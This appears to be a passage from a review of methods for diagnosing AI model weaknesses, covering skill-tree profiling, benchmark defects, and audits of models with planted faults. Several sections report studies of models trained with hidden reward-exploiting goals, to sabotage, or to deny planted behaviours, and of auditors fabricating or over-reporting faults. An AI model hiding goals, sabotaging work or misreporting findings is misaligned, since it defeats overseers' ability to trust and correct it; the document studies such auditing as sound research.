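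In a trial with a known difficulty built in, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. It got 65% wrong when getting from project to code took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. This gap in error rates was 67 points on the half of the questions used for discovery and 48 on the held-out half. JANUS confirmed six properties, but five of them involved the long chains of lookups, so those five reflected a single weakness. A diagnosing model that lists overlapping slices can likewise make one problem look like several.

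JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, but this is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. In simulations with the same sample sizes, it confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and only gaps of at least 36 points were confirmed about 80% of the time. JANUS also guarded less well against chance findings than an older method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks results by how unlikely they would be by chance and adjusts the cut-off to the number of tests. On the LongBench questions with the errors shuffled, so that every finding was false, JANUS reported at least one finding in 8.5% of trials and Benjamini–Hochberg in 1.4%. Both used the same held-out check, and without it the figures were 23.0% and 4.6%.

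### How EvalTree finds weak skills

EvalTree, the system that sorts benchmark questions into a tree of skills, works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini by default, reads each question and its reference solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required. It does not see the target model's answers.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings end up close together.
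3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into 2 to 10 groups, whichever number gives the best silhouette score, and then divides each group again in the same way. It stops when no division scores above zero.
4. Working upwards from the single questions, the language model summarises the skills in each group in one description.
5. At each node of the tree, a binomial test compares the target model's accuracy with a threshold, τ, chosen by the user. The node counts as weak if a model with a true accuracy of τ would do that badly less than 5% of the time.
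6. Starting at the top, EvalTree reports a node if it has at least five questions and counts as weak, and if all its children with at least 20 questions also count as weak. Otherwise it moves down to the children.

The condition on the children is meant to prevent reports like "algebra" when only abstract algebra is weak. It also means the reported slices never overlap.

EvalTree runs a test at every node and does not correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users allow for it when they choose τ. Setting τ well below the model's average accuracy helps. With τ at 40%, a node of 25 questions counts as weak if the model gets 5 or fewer right, which happens only 0.2% of the time if its true accuracy there is 50%. Small nodes remain a problem. At the same τ, a node of six questions counts as weak if the model fails all six. This happens about 1.6%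 of the time at a true accuracy of 50%, and a large tree can contain many nodes of that size.

The first four steps don't use the scores, so the groups aren't drawn around the failures. Researchers can place new questions in the finished tree by writing a skill phrase for each and following the nearest group down at each level. When Zeng and colleagues did this with held-out questions from the same benchmarks, accuracy in the weak nodes was generally below τ, as expected.

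### Testing the weaknesses it reports

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the target model failed and 50 that it solved, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those with the lowest scores. QualEval makes a single list of about 20 skills, assigns each question to two of them, and reports the lowest-scoring skills.

Their low-performance test is close to the four-step procedure above. They split MATH into 4,000 questions for profiling and 1,000 for testing. For each reported weakness, they used GPT-4o mini to check every test question and its solution and select the questions that required that skill. They then measured the target model's accuracy on the selected questions. Average accuracy was lowest for the weaknesses EvalTree reported, regardless of the length of the list, both on MATH and on a set of real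 chatbot requests.

The individual results are more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B solved 48.7% of the MATH test questions overall. EvalTree's list of weaknesses for this model included polynomial equations with complex roots, where it solved 16.7%, but also numeral systems, where it solved 46.5%. TextDiff's list included the topic with the lowest score, trigonometric equations at 11.1%, but also matrices and determinants, where the model solved 60%. A reader could not tell from the text of TextDiff's report which of these two weaknesses was real.

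Low accuracy shows that the reported weaknesses exist, but it cannot reveal what a report has missed. For that, Zeng and colleagues needed a model with known weaknesses, so they made up its scores. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. GPT-4o mini identified the questions that each one affected. A question that involved m of the weaknesses got a correct answer with probability

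0.7 × dᵐ

In the most extreme version, d was 0.2, so the imaginary model solved 70% of unaffected questions, 14% of those involving one weakness and under 3% of those involving two. Each method then had to identify the weaknesses from the scores. Precision is the share of what a method reported that fell within the real weaknesses, recall is the share of the real weaknesses that it covered, and F1 combines the two.

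| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval's near-perfect recall is less impressive because its list of ten skills was broad enough to cover almost any weakness. One of the skills was "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies". EvalTree missed more weaknesses, but it was the only one of the three methods to name Vieta's formulas.

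This test favours EvalTree because all ten weaknesses were mathematical skills, the categories EvalTree uses to divide questions. It would have had more trouble with a weakness that depended on the length of the problem or the format of the answer, because its labels describe neither. Made-up scores are also less messy than real failures, which is a reason to plant faults in real models instead. Zeng and colleagues' third test concerns the remedy, since they trained models on data aimed at the reported weaknesses.

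Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, repeated the held-out comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, used half to find weaknesses, and checked whether those weaknesses ranked in the same order of severity on the other half. EvalTree's rankings often didn't match. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the rank correlations for the five models ranged from −0.87 to 0.42. Yet the models scored 3.8 to 22.5 points below their own averages on the weak groups EvalTree selected. A developer could reasonably believe that EvalTree had found weak areas on BBH without trusting how it ranked them.

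Chen and colleagues' own system, TIDE, had rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00 across the four benchmarks. At each node, a language model proposes several ways to divide the questions, using only their text. TIDE then uses the scores to choose among them, preferring divisions that make each model's results more uniform within groups and the differences between models larger. Because the scores help shape the groups, the method itself partly creates the gaps on the profiling set, so only the held-out results count as evidence. High correlations can also arise by chance when the lists are short. Two random rankings of four weaknesses have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly.

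Some of the contrasts that TIDE finds may rest on very few questions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on contract law reasoning and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, which could be 7 and 8 correct answers out of 9, or 14 and 16 out of 18. Anyone who reports a score on a slice should also give the number of questions.

### Whether the description fits this model in particular

A weakness can show up again on fresh questions and still be true of almost every model, since some questions are hard. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested whether a written description captures something particular to one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, called report cards, by reading a model's answers in small batches and revising its summary after each batch. Another model then received the cards of two models and both models' answers to the same three new questions, in random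 order. It had to match the answers to the cards, and random guessing would have been right half the time.

The other model's card is the control in this test because it has the same form and covers the same subject. If the guesser cannot tell which card belongs to which model, the cards contain little that is specific to either one.

The guesser matched 75% of cases correctly in high school mathematics and 62% in high school biology. These figures need a baseline because one model may be better overall. A simple rule that ignored the cards and assigned the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score was right 72% of the time in mathematics and 62% in biology. Across seven academic subjects, the guesser, using the cards, beat this rule by at most three percentage points. In these subjects, then, the cards' detailed claims about particular topics helped the guesser little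 beyond knowing which model was stronger.

The cards did much better than the rule on two sets of questions about AI safety, for example 74% against 56% on whether a model would agree to changes in its goals. Showing the guesser a few sample answers from each model instead of the cards worked even better, at 90%. But many of those answers contained characteristic phrases, so the guesser could recognise a model by its style. When the researchers removed the style by paraphrasing the answers or keeping only the final choice, the guesser did better with the cards than with the samples.

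In a separate test, a model judge read pairs of cards and picked the better model, and the resulting ratings tracked the models' actual performance more closely than a general chatbot leaderboard did. A card could pass that test by describing a model's overall strength correctly, even if it got the specific weaknesses wrong. The matching test is more relevant to a diagnosis, preferably with two models of similar overall accuracy so that general strength can't be used to tell them apart.

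### Failures found by active search

The methods so far start from an existing set of questions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that writes new questions and goes looking for failures. Some of its new questions move to unfamiliar topics, and others are small variations on a question it has already tried. It keeps all the questions in a search tree and decides which branch to explore next by calculating, for each question v that grew out of a question u,

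failure rate of v's offspring + β√(ln N(u) / N(v))

where N counts how often the search has built on a question. The first term favours branches where the target model has failed a lot, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected, with β setting the balance. The model that writes the questions can run Python code and search the web to establish the right answers.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures by subject and type of error. To describe a group, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. The pairs are meant to show where the weakness stops, and other diagnosing systems could easily copy this. In tests on five target models, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group.

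The error rates from such a search do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search targets areas where failures are common. They also depend on which model writes the questions. On average, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions it wrote itself, 32% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B. To test a weakness found this way, one would use its description to write a rule for which questions belong, generate a new batch that fits the rule and a matched batch that doesn't, and keep every question whatever the result. Huang and colleagues instead had five people rate the descriptions against examples from the same group. The average rating for faithfulness was 4.3 out of 5, which shows that the descriptions matched the failures they came from.

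The same five people judged that about 94% of the generated questions had correct reference answers. That is a good rate, but if the other 6% were equally common among the questions behind GPT-5.2's 29% error rate, and GPT-5.2 had answered all of them correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would be due to incorrect reference answers. A search for failures also tends to select faulty questions, because a correct answer marked wrong looks the same as a real failure.

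### When the test is at fault

Fresh questions do not help if they have the same fault as the original ones. Zeng and colleagues found an example when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models, such as Alpaca 13B, in a category that EvalTree described as "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". This looked like a surprising weakness in two of the strongest models of the time.

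In this category, 19.5% of requests were toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. The stronger models tended to refuse them, and voters preferred the models that complied. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters in this category chose it 87% of the time. More votes of the same kind would have confirmed the low ranking more precisely. The location claim was true of the votes, but the developers of GPT-4 would have been wrong to treat the low ranking as a failure of communication.

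Faulty tasks are common in benchmarks for agents, where a task includes instructions, a working environment and an automatic check of the result. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so the original scores were still useful for choosing between them. But they are less reliable for showing where an agent is weak, because defects concentrated in one category can make every agent look weak in that category.

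Hu, Shukla and Huang (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a system called AutoTriage to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault in a failed run. Faults in the task include ambiguous instructions, broken environments and tests that pass or fail at random. People first classified failures from a software engineering benchmark and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

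The researchers then tested three models as investigators, each with three levels of access. An investigator could read only the text of the run, explore the files without changing them, or work in a full copy of the environment where it could run code and repeat the tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with full access agreed best with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.833, about 90% of the human figure. The ability to run code helped some models more than others. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers 158 failures from two benchmarks. The share of faulty tasks differed substantially between them, so the defect rate in one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate in another.

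The weaker investigators consistently attributed too many failures to faulty tasks, giving plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. A developer who used one to clean up a benchmark would discard valid tasks that exposed real weaknesses, and the target model's score would rise even though the model hadn't improved.

Suspecting a defect is also easier than identifying it. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested models on defects that benchmark authors had already acknowledged and fixed. Giving a model credit whenever it correctly called a task defective overstated its detection rate by up to 54 percentage points, compared with requiring it to name the right defect. By the stricter count, GPT-5.4 found between 35% and 60% of the defects.

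An audit can also mislead if it covers only the failures in the suspect slice. Suppose a reviewer examines the 42 failures on mixed-unit problems in the invented example and finds that 10 were correct answers in an unexpected format. Accuracy in the slice rises from 58% to 68%, and its gap with the other problems seems to shrink from 24 points to 14. But if the same proportion of the 162 failures outside the slice were also correct answers, accuracy there would rise from 82% to about 86%, and the gap would still be about 18 points. The reviewer should therefore sample failures from both sides, without knowing which side each came from. Sampling successes is useful too, because grading that is too lenient can hide a real weakness by accepting wrong answers, while grading that is too strict can create a false one.

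## Measuring a diagnosing model on faults planted in advance

Zeng and colleagues could measure what EvalTree missed only because they had made up the scores and so knew every weakness in them. A tester can do something similar with a real model by planting a fault in it. In the invented example, the tester could train a copy of the maths model on worked solutions that skip unit conversions, and then ask the diagnosing model what is wrong with the copy. Such tests measure how often the diagnosing model is right about models like those tested, but they don't confirm any particular diagnosis.

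A sound test has five steps:

1. Plant a fault in a copy of the target model and check that the copy really shows it.
2. Hide the fault. Neither the prompt nor the tools should reveal which models have one.
3. Mix in clean models, which have no planted fault.
4. Before any run, fix the rule that decides whether a report names the fault.
5. Run the diagnosing model several times on each model and apply the rule.

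The check in the first step is easy to neglect. It matters because a diagnosing model that finds nothing in a copy where the fault wasn't successfully planted has made no mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took seven of their test models from a public collection with planted behaviours, after screening out those that didn't clearly behave differently from the original model.

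Three figures summarise the results. The detection rate is the share of runs on faulty models in which the report names the planted fault. The share of false reports is the share of reported faults that fail a check on the target model. The clean-report rate is the share of runs on clean models in which the report lists at least one fault. The detection rate means little without the other two, because a diagnosing model that listed every conceivable fault would have a detection rate of 100%.

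### A blinded audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, followed all of these steps in November 2026. The diagnosing model was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, but the target models were much simpler programs that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Because the targets were so simple, Liu and Yang could plant faults of an exact size and check every report with a program.

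The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Liu and Yang trained the target models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 later ones for testing. Each model used 25 facts recorded at entry, such as age and blood pressure, to predict one of two outcomes, either death within six months or being dead or dependent at six months. Each outcome had four models: a logistic regression, a neural network, a set of gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate curve for each input. Each of these eight clean models had three faulty copies, one for each kind of fault, which made 24 faulty models.

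The models' output is the log-odds of a bad outcome, f(x) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk for a patient x. Liu and Yang planted each fault by adding something to this output:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** They subtracted 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their visual field. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** They added −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where x₀ is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness used to raise the log-odds by 1, this takes away 2, so drowsiness now lowers them by 1.
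- **An implausible step.** They added or subtracted 1 for every patient above some cut-off, such as an age of 69.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. Its only tool was a calculator with a function that returned the target model's prediction for any patient GPT-6 Astra made up. The prompt asked for a description of what the target model computes and separate lists of its problems and unexpected relationships. It described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them, and it allowed an empty list. Before the first run, Liu and Yang stopped the calculator's error messages from exposing the layer of code that added the fault. After the runs, they checked the tool calls and found no attempt in them to look inside a target model.

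A program judged the reports. A reported step counted as a match if it had the right input and direction and its cut-off differed from the true one by at most 10% of the input's range. A reported subgroup counted as a match if the patients it shared with the planted one made up at least half of all patients in the two combined.

GPT-6 Astra named the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs count as 24 independent trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression with a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest planted reversal, since the factor's average effect in the clean model was 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors.

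A script that Liu and Yang wrote, which used no language model, found all 24 faults, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is uneven, because the script searched for exactly these three kinds of fault, had a list of established risk factors and used the same measures as the check. GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and search procedure. The script wasn't trivial to write, since an earlier version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes. Still, a script may well be the better tool for someone who already knows which kinds of fault to expect.

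### Why most of the reported problems failed the check

The 96 runs produced 1,132 reports of problems, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the target models. A step or subgroup passed if its average effect on the log-odds was at least 0.25, enough to raise a 50% risk to 56%. A reversed risk factor passed if its average effect on the log-odds was negative. They had expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did. They then sorted the failures by what the target model did.

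| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but too small | Real for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed factor | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small steps, and nearly all of these came from the two kinds of model built out of steps. A decision tree gives every patient between two cut-offs the same value, so the predicted risk jumps a little at each cut-off. GPT-6 Astra reported many of these jumps as problems. Their median size was 0.15, which turns a 50% risk into 54%. The jumps exist in the target model, so the reports are faithful, but a doctor might not want them corrected. The "too small" category is also generous, because Liu and Yang defined it after seeing the results and set no lower limit. About an eighth of the steps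 in it were under 0.05.

The remaining 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, described something that the program could not find in the target model. Only 9% of the reported steps were missing from the model, compared with 55% of the reported reversals, which are claims that a risk factor worked backwards. At least 21 of the 22 reversals that passed were planted, because 21 runs found a planted reversal and a match counted as a pass. The program therefore confirmed almost none of the other reversals it checked.

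### How much a reported problem should change a reader's mind

Suppose someone doesn't know whether a model is faulty and receives a report that lists a problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is faulty should be multiplied by

P(report lists a problem | faulty) / P(report lists a problem | clean)

On the clean stroke models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, a rate of 0.875. Even if every run on a faulty model did the same, a report that lists a problem would multiply the odds of a fault by only 1/0.875, or about 1.14. That would raise a 50% chance of a fault to about 53%. A longer list isn't stronger evidence of a fault, because runs on clean models listed 17.3 problems on average, while runs on faulty models listed 10.0.

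The first item on the list is much more informative if someone checks it on the target model. In 68 of the 72 runs on faulty models, the first item was the planted fault. In the 24 runs on clean models, the first item passed the check 6 times. A first item that passes multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by at least (68/72)/(6/24), or about 3.8, which raises a 50% chance to 79%. A first item that fails, or an empty list, multiplies the odds by at most (4/72)/(18/24), or about 0.07, which lowers a 50% chance to 7%. These figures are rough because they rest on eight clean models, and smaller faults might not come first. The check needs only more queries and no record of what happened to the patients. Liu and Yang suggest using a language model to propose problems and a program to check each one before a person reads it.

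### Patterns that are in the model but not in the patients

GPT-6 Astra also had to write a formula that reproduced each target model's predictions. Its formulas were very faithful on patients from the later period, accounting for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula fitted by an analyst. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42.

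Much of what they faithfully described was noise. From the eight clean models, GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors. Of these, 68 (11%) held in the later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs given random directions. A conventional statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that the training data also supported, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%. All 17 established relationships that the scan picked out held, so strong effects were detectable in the later data.

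A developer who wants to repair a model needs a faithful account of what it computes, including the noise. But that account doesn't establish that the relationship holds in patients, which it must for anyone hoping to learn about strokes.

### Functions with known descriptions

Testing an explainer on known answers predates the current models. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) used more than 2,000 small functions, written to stand in for parts of a neural network. Some did arithmetic, some edited strings, and some responded to words on a theme such as road transport. Many had a deliberate irregularity. One returned the capital of any country outside South America, but "undefined" for South American countries. A language model could run each function on inputs it chose and then had to describe the function.

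The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. It often found the general rule but missed a small region where the function behaved differently. Its choice of inputs also limited its success. On the functions that responded to a theme, it succeeded 56% of the time when it picked its own words and 89% when it started from a supplied list that included two relevant ones. It tended to try common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders.

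FIND also shows how much a model's success rate depends on the scoring method. Schwettmann and colleagues scored GPT-4 on string functions in two ways. It succeeded 23% of the time when its code had to reproduce the function's output exactly on ten test inputs, and 82% of the time when another model used its verbal description to pick the function's real output from three candidates. Random guessing would score 33% on the second test, and a vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated candidates.

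GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform, but choosing which inputs to test is still a problem. A program can vary the stroke models' 25 inputs one at a time, but a language model accepts any text, and a fault may appear only in conversations that nobody thinks to try.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a language model with a secret goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. Three of the teams identified the goal. A human team can take such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published the same year, describes an agent that took the same test repeatedly. Working alone, the agent identified the goal 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. The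 success rate rose to 42% when another layer of the system pooled the findings of many parallel runs. The developers had also used this test while building the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

Testing on one model with one hidden behaviour can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on invented documents that described it. They then gave each model one of two kinds of further training to stop it from admitting to the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

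With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The most helpful tool, which used a second model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who had tested only on the first group would have greatly overestimated how well the agent does on harder models.

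Some failures resembled plausible misdiagnoses a developer might receive in practice. One planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent mistook this for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it had summaries that described the behaviour directly. A tool that altered the target model's activations to make it more honest lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

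The AuditBench figures are detection rates under a lenient rule. The agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is right, so a successful report can contain nine false claims. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean one. The list of 14 behaviours is also public now, and a newer diagnosing model that had memorised it could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without messaging the target model. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used a stricter standard for the content of a guess in its search for planted preferences. A report had to name the preference itself, such as one for owls, and "the model seems biased" counted as a failure.

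In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who then had two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. Only one of the three saboteurs could be identified from the agent's own summaries and average scores, even though the agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. The agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, into one report.

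The benign models caused some of this difficulty, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their average scores. Two benign models are also too few to measure the rate of false accusations, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

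### How the request affects reports on clean models

In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026), Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues measured how the wording of a request changes both detection and false alarms. They wrote 48 pairs of backtests, programs that run a trading strategy on past prices to see how it would have done. Each pair had a sound version and a copy with one methodological flaw. They showed the code to DeepSeek V4 Flash with three different prompts.

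| Prompt | Flawed backtests flagged | Sound backtests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Find any flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Also lists the eight kinds of flaw | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Also mentions that sound backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the first prompt, only 35 of the 80 flagged backtests had a flaw, so a flag was slight evidence that the code was sound. Many of the false alarms cited lines that protected against a flaw. The reminder that sound backtests are common eliminated all the false alarms without reducing detections, but GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 of the 48 sound backtests despite the reminder. The role assigned in the prompt mattered too. DeepSeek flagged 5 sound backtests when the last prompt gave it the role of "skeptical reviewer". It identified the right lines in all 48 flawed backtests but proposed the wrong kind of fix for 6 of them.

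Other studies confirm that over-reporting depends on the situation. In Arslan (2026), *Audit Without Verification*, a model that reviewed reports from a chain of agents made no accusations in 7,996 fault-free cases where every agent had stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the reviewer blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of fault-free cases with one set of agents and 62.6% with another. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that had to find planted absurdities in more documents than it could handle and made up plausible ones of its own.

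A fault reported in a clean model may be real, because "clean" only means that nobody planted a fault. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested a language model on scientific code and results. The model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and 8 of those flags were right. In most of those 8 cases, the accompanying write-up misstated where the program got its inputs. So someone should read the fault reports on clean models before counting them as errors.

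### Whether success carries over to natural faults

Planted faults differ from natural ones in several ways, most of which make the planted ones easier to find. The most obvious difference is size. The planted steps and subgroups in the stroke models shifted the log-odds by a full unit, and the only fault that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest reversal. A single miss can't show the size at which detection starts to fail, but a tester can find it by planting the same fault at several sizes and reporting the detection rate for each.

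The diagnosing model may also be told what to look for. The stroke prompt described the three kinds of problem, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what a language model finds without that description. The backtest results suggest that being told matters. Without the list of flaws, DeepSeek found all six cases of look-ahead, a well-known error in which a strategy uses information from the future, but only one of six cases where the flaw was in how the code prepared the data.

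Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, saw a similar effect in models with no planted faults. They used a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke a behaviour in another, and a panel of judges scores the result from 1 to 10. The behaviour was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When the auditing model could read the target model's transcripts from a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that a description of the behaviour helped more than the transcripts. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score in two pairings. So a detection rate from one set-up may not apply to another, even when the diagnosing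 model and target model are the same.

How a fault gets into a model also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise diffusely during ordinary training, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internal representations. The large gap between their document-trained and conversation-trained models makes this warning more credible.

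Natural faults also come in combinations, but most of these tests plant one fault at a time. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with two planted defects per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro named both in 78 of 100 tasks, but in 57 of those it also reported defects that weren't there, so only 21 answers were exactly right. Faults can also hide one another. If a stroke model subtracted 1 for women who had lost half their visual field and added 1 for everyone over 69, the two faults would cancel out for women over 69 with that vision loss. An auditor who tested only older patients would find no error for these women.

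The best evidence that a method that works on planted faults also works on natural ones comes from testing it on both, as Kane and colleagues did. Their method tests for one suspected behaviour by training the target model on blatant examples of it while updating only a small fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has a hidden tendency toward the behaviour should learn it with fewer parameters than a model without one. On five planted behaviours, the method distinguished the faulty models from their clean counterparts, while ten prompting techniques could not.

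Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary released model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they updated 5% of the parameters, the model showed the first behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training and didn't show the other two at all, which agrees with the search. However, the method can only test a behaviour that someone already suspects, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

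Open-ended investigation of a real incident is harder. *How good are slop vestigators* describes a benchmark based on a case in which AI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. The diagnosing models had the site's logs and up to two hours to work out what had happened. Their scores depended mainly on how many of 38 findings from a human investigation their reports covered. Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.5%, although a weaker model took over in some of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%. Astra's score isn't comparable with its 96% on the stroke models, because the tasks are very different and the benchmark only measures agreement with the human report. But part of its low score came from poor choices about what to include, whereas on the stroke models it had almost always put the planted fault first. When the researchers allowed a longer report, its coverage rose by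 6 percentage points, more than for any other model they tried this with.

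## Testing a proposed cause by editing the input and rerunning

A diagnosing model can find nearly every planted fault and still be wrong about the cause of a real failure. If a tester can run the target model, they can check the proposed cause directly by changing it in the input and rerunning the model.

### The procedure

1. State what the diagnosis predicts and how large a change would confirm it.
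2. Write a yes/no question that defines the behaviour and that a grader can answer from a single response, such as "Is the final answer wrong?"
3. Edit only the feature that the diagnosis names.
4. Make a placebo edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves the named feature in place.
5. Run the target model many times on the original and on both edited versions, with the same settings.
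6. Have the grader answer the question for every response without knowing which version it came from, and compare the rates.

The yes/no question is necessary because a language model writes text. Older methods for explaining classifiers look for a small change to the input that flips the decision, but *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a generative model usually makes no discrete decision that could flip. It also samples its responses, so it may get a problem wrong in one run and right in the next. The tester therefore has to compare frequencies:

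effect of an edit = share of runs with the behaviour before the edit − share after it

The placebo edit is necessary because even slight changes to a prompt can alter the output unexpectedly, as Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a minor edit.

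### A worked example

In the invented example, length caused the errors, so converting the units should change nothing. Suppose a second maths model has received the same diagnosis. One of its problems involves a 120 cm shelf and a 1.5 m wall, and the model gets it wrong in 24 of 30 runs. When the tester changes "120 cm" to "1.2 m", the model gets it wrong in 9 of 30 runs. The placebo edit changes "120 cm" to "1,200 mm", which leaves the units mixed, and the model gets that version wrong in 22 of 30 runs.

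For two error rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

| Comparison | Error rates | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and edit | 80% and 30% | 50 points | 28 to 72 |
| Original and placebo | 80% and 73% | 7 points | −15 to 28 |
| Placebo and edit | 73% and 30% | 43 points | 21 to 66 |

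The comparison between placebo and edit is the fairest, because both rewrite the same quantity and only the placebo still mixes units. It is good evidence that mixed units cause errors on this problem. Other causes remain, since the model still fails in 30% of runs without mixed units. Rewording alone could also have an effect, because the placebo's interval includes effects of up to 28 points.

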